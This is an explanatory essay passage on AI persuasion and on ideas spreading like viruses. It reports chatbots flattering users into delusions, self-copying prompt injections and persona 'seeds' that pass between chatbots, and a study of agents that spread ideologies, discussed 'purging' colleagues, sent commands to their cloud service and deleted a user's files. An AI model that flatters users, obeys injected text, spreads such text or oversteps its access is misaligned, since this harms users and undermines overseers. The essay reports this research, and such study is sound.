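Chen and colleagues measured this right after the conversation. In the 2025 trials, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after a month, which would leave 7 or 8 of the 20. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their 2026 participants after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. At that rate, about 3 of the 20 would still support the policy. This is a rough estimate because it combines different issues in different countries, but 3 people in 100 could decide a close election.

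People who start out opposed are the hardest test of irresistible persuasion. In the 2026 experiments, 48 percent of them supported the proposal after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group. This is a remarkable result for 15 minutes of typing, but the most persuasive systems in the trial still failed to win over slightly more than half, even with the listener's full attention.

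### Why people hold out

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most of us think. If listeners had routinely believed things that harmed them, he reasons, evolution would have favored those who stopped listening, and communication would have died out. People therefore check what they hear against what they already believe, ask whether the speaker is competent and means well, and demand better reasons for more surprising claims. Mercier thinks that propaganda and political advertising mostly fail, and work best when they tell people what they already want to hear.

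The trials fit this account in some ways, since people respond to what look like reasons and become more guarded when a source proves unreliable. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz for money while a persuader argued for either the right or the wrong answer. The persuader was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money for succeeding. People chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 59.9 percent for the human persuaders. When Claude argued for wrong answers, accuracy was 55.1 percent, compared with 70.2 percent among people working alone. But Claude's lead over the human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about 1 point with each question. People who had confidently rejected one of Claude's wrong answers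 followed it less often afterward.

That defense requires the listener to know enough to catch a mistake, and on most political questions people don't. Careful scrutiny also doesn't help much if the claims sound plausible and nobody looks them up. A friendly manner may make people even less cautious. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes research at Penn State in which people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when it was badly wrong. Some training seems to help people resist persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who had played the part of a language model in training had 42 percent lower odds of being persuaded afterward, though the result was barely statistically significant.

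The best reply to Mercier is that a single conversation with a stranger is a poor test of the situations people fear. A companion chatbot might talk to someone every day for years, remember their worries and become the one they trust most. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and they point out that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective. Control of information would also weaken the checks Mercier describes, because looking a claim up or asking a friend is no protection if the same company supplies the search results, the news and the chatbot that has become the friend. Rife's church in *Snow Crash* has a similar hold over the people on the Raft.

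The listener could also have an AI. Some safety researchers argue that recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one, so an equally capable assistant could warn its user. Others doubt that this would work for moral and philosophical questions, where nobody can check the answer and a manipulative conversation may look just like an honest one. If the first group is right, a large gap between the attacker's AI and the listener's is probably more dangerous than persuasive AI in general.

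### Delusions after long chatbot use

By October 2025 Altman was more worried about accidental persuasion by AI than about a deliberate takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. That spring ChatGPT had already convinced Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break encryption. Brooks spent about 300 hours talking to it over three weeks. The *New York Times* reported that he asked the chatbot more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and it kept reassuring him. He stopped believing in it after he described it to Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly false.

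In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology manager in Connecticut with a history of mental illness, killed his mother and himself. He had posted conversations in which ChatGPT endorsed his belief that she was plotting against him.

Nobody has a good estimate of how often chatbots cause delusions. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 percent of its users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, this comes to about 560,000 people, but it includes people who were already ill. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander tried to isolate the chatbots' contribution by asking readers of his blog about people they knew. He estimated roughly 1 case per 10,000 people per year, or 1 in 100,000 if he counted only clear psychosis in people with no earlier sign of it. His readers are not a random sample, and they were guessing about other people's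 medical histories, so even the order of magnitude is uncertain.

Flattery is the most likely mechanism. Developers train chatbots partly on users' approval, and users tend to approve of agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it praised users excessively, and the company blamed the weight it had given to users' immediate reactions. In a long conversation, such a model can elaborate on a user's strange idea in fluent detail, which the user then treats as independent confirmation. Models vary widely in how often they agree with false claims. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a study of seven models in which researchers kept repeating a false statement. The lowest rate at which a model affirmed the statement was 0.08 percent of its responses, and the highest was 12.3 percent.

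Psychiatrists disagree about how much chatbots contribute to these delusions. One view is that the chatbot only supplies the theme of an illness that would have appeared anyway. Delusions have long drawn on new technology, such as radio and television, and someone entering a manic episode may talk for hours to anything that answers. But unlike a radio, a chatbot can agree with a user's delusion and help develop it, and some of the people in the reported cases had no known history of psychosis. Chatbots probably worsen or bring on delusions in some vulnerable people, but case reports cannot show how many of them would have stayed well without a chatbot.

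These harms are very unlike Da5id's injury in the novel. They depend on the user understanding the words, they build up over weeks, and usually nobody chose the belief in advance. Brooks also recovered by asking for a second opinion, which Da5id could not do.

### What the companies test

Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind points out in the University of Birmingham piece that a model's ability to persuade can also help someone eat better or give up a bad habit, so companies can't simply remove it. They have to decide how much persuasion is too much and what counts as harmful, and the three leading developers have given different answers.

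In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists the abilities that call for extra precautions. A model reaches the framework's threshold for manipulation if people could misuse it to substantially and systematically change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The company tests for this partly by having people talk to models it has told to manipulate them.

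OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, rated models for persuasion on a scale from low to critical, and the company compared the models' arguments with those people had posted on a Reddit debating forum. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework and said it would instead rely on rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Later that year it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests.

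In 2024, Anthropic compared arguments by its Claude models with human-written ones and found that its best model was about as persuasive as people. In its safety policy that October, the company acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but set no threshold, saying the ability was not yet well enough understood. The company has since tested whether its models flatter simulated users or encourage their delusions.

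Testing real people over longer periods is more expensive. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked nearly 1,000 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, but measured loneliness and dependence rather than changes in belief.

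## Can ideas written by AI spread from mind to mind like a virus?

In experiments, AI agents can pass ideas to one another in a way that justifies the comparison with a virus. The evidence that AI-written ideas spread this way among people is much weaker. The persuasion trials measured only the AI's effect on the person it talked to, and an idea spreads only if that person goes on to convince others.

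### Memes and what people do to them

In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins (1976) coined the word "meme" for a unit of culture that people pass on by imitation, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a way of building arches. He argued that natural selection works on anything that gets copied, so the memes that people most readily remember and repeat become common, whether or not they benefit anyone. His colleague N. K. Humphrey compared planting a meme in someone's mind to a virus taking over a cell.

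In *Viruses of the Mind* (1991), Dawkins wrote that a virus needs surroundings that copy information accurately and carry out the instructions in it. Cells and computers do both very well. Dawkins thought that brains do both less well but well enough, since accents stay recognizable for generations and most children take up their parents' religion. He also pointed out that a computer virus that instantly wrecks every machine it reaches won't spread far. The bitmap in *Snow Crash* has this problem, because it leaves Da5id unable to show it to anyone else.

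Percival, in *Dawkins and Incurable Mind Viruses*, objects that comparing ideas to viruses plays down the role of truth and logic in the survival of theories. The more damaging objection is that ideas may not be copied the way viruses are. Dawkins admitted in 1976 that he was on "shaky ground" on this point, because a scientist who passes on an idea usually changes it. Sperber (2000), in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture*, went further and argued that even a chain of near-identical copies need not involve inheritance. For example, one person's laugh can set off a similar laugh in someone else, but the second person did not learn how to laugh from the first.

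According to Scott-Phillips, the two main schools in the study of cultural evolution agree that people both copy and reconstruct ideas, but disagree about how much the reconstruction matters. If each listener rebuilds a harmful idea from what they already know and care about, its designer can't count on the tenth person believing what the first one did.

### Memetic hazards and information hazards

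People often mention memetic hazards together with information hazards, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as risks from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is an information hazard even if nobody repeats it, because it only has to reach one capable and malicious person. A memetic hazard can be entirely false, and it does its damage by reaching many people.

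Bostrom's class includes some cases that come close. He lists photosensitive epilepsy, which belongs with the cognitohazards in Hern's column, and the "Werther effect", named after a wave of suicides that followed the publication of a Goethe novel in 1774. Several studies have since linked press coverage of prominent suicides to further suicides. This is probably the best-supported example of a harmful idea spreading among people, although newspapers do much of the spreading.

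### When does an idea keep spreading?

The answer depends on how many new adopters each adopter wins on average. Suppose that a chatbot convinces 100 people of something and each of them wins over 0.8 others. The next rounds bring in 80 people, then 64, then 51, and the total approaches

$$100 + 80 + 64 + \dots = \frac{100}{1 - 0.8} = 500.$$

If each adopter persuades 1.2 others, every round of new adopters is 20% larger than the last. Starting with 100 people, the tenth round adds about 620 and the twentieth about 3,800, and growth continues until adopters run short of people who might still accept the idea. Sustained growth requires each adopter to persuade more than one other person on average, so a small increase near that threshold can have a large effect. At 0.9, the idea reaches 1,000 people in total, including the original 100, while at 1.1 only the size of the population limits the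 total.

Each adopter of an idea produces as many new adopters as the number of people they tell multiplied by the share who accept it. The idea keeps spreading only if that number averages more than one, so if adopters each tell five people, more than a fifth of those people must accept it. Persuasive AI doesn't automatically raise this number, because people convinced by a chatbot must then convince their friends without its speed or its supply of factual claims. AI therefore seems more likely to increase the number of initial adopters than to make an idea spread on its own, unless those adopters send their friends to the chatbot. A company whose chatbot already talks to hundreds of millions of people has little need for such referrals.

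### Chatbot personas that users passed on

In the spring of 2025, some ChatGPT users began to report that their chatbot had "awakened". For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) read hundreds of accounts, possibly thousands, mostly on Reddit. Typically, a user introduced the chatbot's persona to several forums, along with a long manifesto that the chatbot had written about its own consciousness, and was soon posting about little else. The personas had strikingly similar interests, above all "the Spiral", a vague symbol of unity and self-awareness.

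Many of these users then published "seeds" or made "spores". Seeds are prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Spores are files that describe a particular persona so that a user can restart it later, if necessary on another company's model. Lopez tried a few of the seeds on ChatGPT 5, a newer model than the one most of these users had, and they worked about half the time. Lopez thinks most of these cases didn't involve psychosis, but calls most of the personas parasitic because they reinforced their users' false beliefs.

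A seed that turns a reader into someone who publishes more seeds would complete the cycle of infection. The report can't show how often this happened, because Lopez gathered the cases by hand from people who had posted about their personas, which left out anyone who read a seed and ignored it. Nobody can tell whether the practice came near the threshold without knowing how many people saw the seeds or how many new users each adopter brought in.

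The users may also have had a common source instead of infecting one another, and the evidence fits that explanation at least as well. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, then a surge around the start of April, shortly after OpenAI updated GPT-4o. Nearly all of the cases seemed to begin with ChatGPT, and they became less frequent in August, when OpenAI briefly retired that model. Some users were upset to find that strangers had published insights they had thought were their own.

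Later work makes the common source more plausible. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, asked a language model to write texts that would spread among AI agents, and noticed themes like those Lopez had described. Consciousness and persistence came up in 96 percent of the model's first attempts and 99 percent of the texts that had proved best at spreading, so the themes were mostly there before any selection. Most of the other models they tried also tended to write about these themes. Two personas that share a mystical vocabulary may therefore have got it from similar tendencies in their underlying models, rather than from each other.

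Lopez's first commenter had a different complaint, that the report left out the users' reasons. The commenter thought that people who believe a sentient being needs their help will naturally post on its behalf, and that calling them hosts is like describing Christianity as an unusual kind of text that makes people build churches. Lopez replied that an organism can be a parasite even if its host is happy, and that the chatbots had also inflated the users' sense of their own importance. The two views are compatible, but the commenter is right that predicting which texts will spread requires knowing what readers believe about AI. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, argues that if the parasite comparison is apt, the concepts of parasitology should yield predictions about the personas.

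### Text that a machine obeys

A language model resembles the novel's Sumerians much more than people do, because it takes in data and commands through the same channel. When someone asks an AI assistant to summarize an email, the software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email into one long text, which the model then continues. Training teaches the model to give the developer's words more authority than the email's, but does not guarantee that it will. Prompt injection occurs when the model wrongly obeys a sentence in the email as an instruction.

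Unlike the bitmap in *Snow Crash*, most prompt injections work through meaning, so they would usually survive translation. Adversarial strings, which are often gibberish to a human reader, are closer to the bitmap. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe strings that make a model repeat them as soon as it reads them. These strings spread well but leave the model unable to do anything else, much like Da5id in his hospital bed.

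People have written self-copying text for a long time. Susan Blackmore recalls in The Skeptic (1997) that readers of Douglas Hofstadter's magazine column sent him "viral sentences", from a bare "Copy me!" to versions that added a curse or a promise of three wishes. A person needs some such reason to copy the sentence, but an AI assistant may simply follow the instruction. Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* (2024) describes an early demonstration in which a self-copying prompt passed between email assistants and exposed private data.

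### Six agents and one convert

Papadopoulos and colleagues, who worked at or with Anthropic, tested whether agents could also spread an idea by persuading one another in ordinary messages. An agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files and write to other agents. The researchers put six agents on a shared coding project and gave one of them an ideology to spread instead of a job. That agent could only send messages. The benign ideologies were concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems, and the harmful ones were world dominance by a single country and AI rule over humans. To find effective wording, the researchers had another model rewrite the agent's instructions over several generations and kept the versions that won the most converts.

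Each of the other five agents had a memory file. At the end, the software told them that their context, the record of the session so far, was about to disappear, and gave them a last chance to write down what was important to them. Another language model then scored each file from 0 to 3. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if its file scored 3, which meant the file clearly advocated the ideology. This measures what an agent chose to record, which may differ from what it would do.

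The benign ideas spread in nearly all of the models. Agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 began writing software to translate whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, though they had no email. The idea of AI rule spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Infected Gemini agents left copies of the message in shared files and discussed "purging" colleagues who had not joined. More serious acts were rare. In 1 of 20 trials, an agent sent commands to the cloud service it was running on.

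The comparison between models is not quite even. The researchers refined the harmful texts only on Gemini 3 Flash, because their attempts on Haiku always failed, so GPT-5.4 and Sonnet were never tested with wording tailored to them. Much of the spread was also broadcasting, since the first agent could message everyone. Adoption was low when that agent could message only one colleague, who then had to convince the rest.

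### A chain of forgetful agents

The second setting was a better test of contagion. Two agents exchanged messages for up to ten turns each, then lost all memory of the conversation. They kept only their files, including one that became part of their instructions the next time they ran. Each newly infected agent then talked to agents that had never seen the text, and the longest chains ran to ten steps.

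Many texts kept spreading but lost their content. For example, a case for American dominance turned into a note about the importance of the Linux computers the agents ran on. Critics of memes describe the same kind of reconstruction in people. But agents can avoid it by copying a text word for word, which people mostly can't do. The rewriting process produced texts that told each agent to do this, and some ideologies then survived ten steps largely intact.

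The researchers also tried texts containing a request for action, such as creating a file advertising a cryptocurrency. Agents that had saved such a text in their instructions infected 55 percent of the agents they met. If *p* is the chance of infection at each meeting, spread requires more than 1/*p* meetings per agent, or about two here. Agents that had saved the text in some other file infected only 17 percent, mainly because they tended to overlook it when they woke, and would have needed about six meetings.

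Harmful texts spread less well because they have to overcome the safety training of every agent they reach, while benign texts only have to interest the agents. Haiku never passed on a harmful ideology, but it did pass on a text that made agents delete a user's files, once the researchers had found wording that made the deletion seem helpful. Some models treated self-copying as a warning sign. Sonnet 4.6 removed the text from its own instructions and warned the agent it met, even when the requested action was harmless. More capable models were not always safer; GPT-5.4 passed on texts that requested actions about as readily as Haiku did.

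Outside the laboratory, the threshold seems harder to reach. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had tens of thousands of agents at its peak. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched its posts up to March 2026 and found about 2,000 that tried to get other agents to spread a message, written by about 400 authors. In each group of these posts they examined, a few accounts had written most of them. Some other agents repeated the messages, but they stopped soon after the main accounts quit posting, so each adopter was evidently persuading far fewer than one other agent on average.

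### A warning that works on agents

The best defense was a single paragraph in the agent's instructions, which warned that some agents carried "mind viruses" and told the agent to refuse any request to do something and pass the request on. This warning stopped the action texts from spreading. The researchers then tested more than 150 new texts against warned agents running Haiku, and none spread past the first agent. In many cases the warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the text from its instructions.

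The warning therefore resembles the nam-shub of Enki, since both are texts that stop other texts from working and can themselves spread. But Enki's hearers lose the ability to understand commands, while a warned agent still understands the request and declines it. The warning works because every successful text in the study openly asked agents to pass it on. It might not stop influence that involves no such request, and Papadopoulos and colleagues cite research in which agents shifted one another's preferences without either side noticing.

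These infection rates don't apply to people. The agents in a chain were generally copies of one model, so wording that worked on the first was likely to work on the next, like a disease in Hiro's field of corn. Most of them started with no history and no task, and agents with a task spread the texts less. The researchers could also test each draft on a fresh copy of the same target, which is impossible with a person. The success of the warning doesn't carry over either, since people have been warned about chain letters and cults for generations and some still fall for both.
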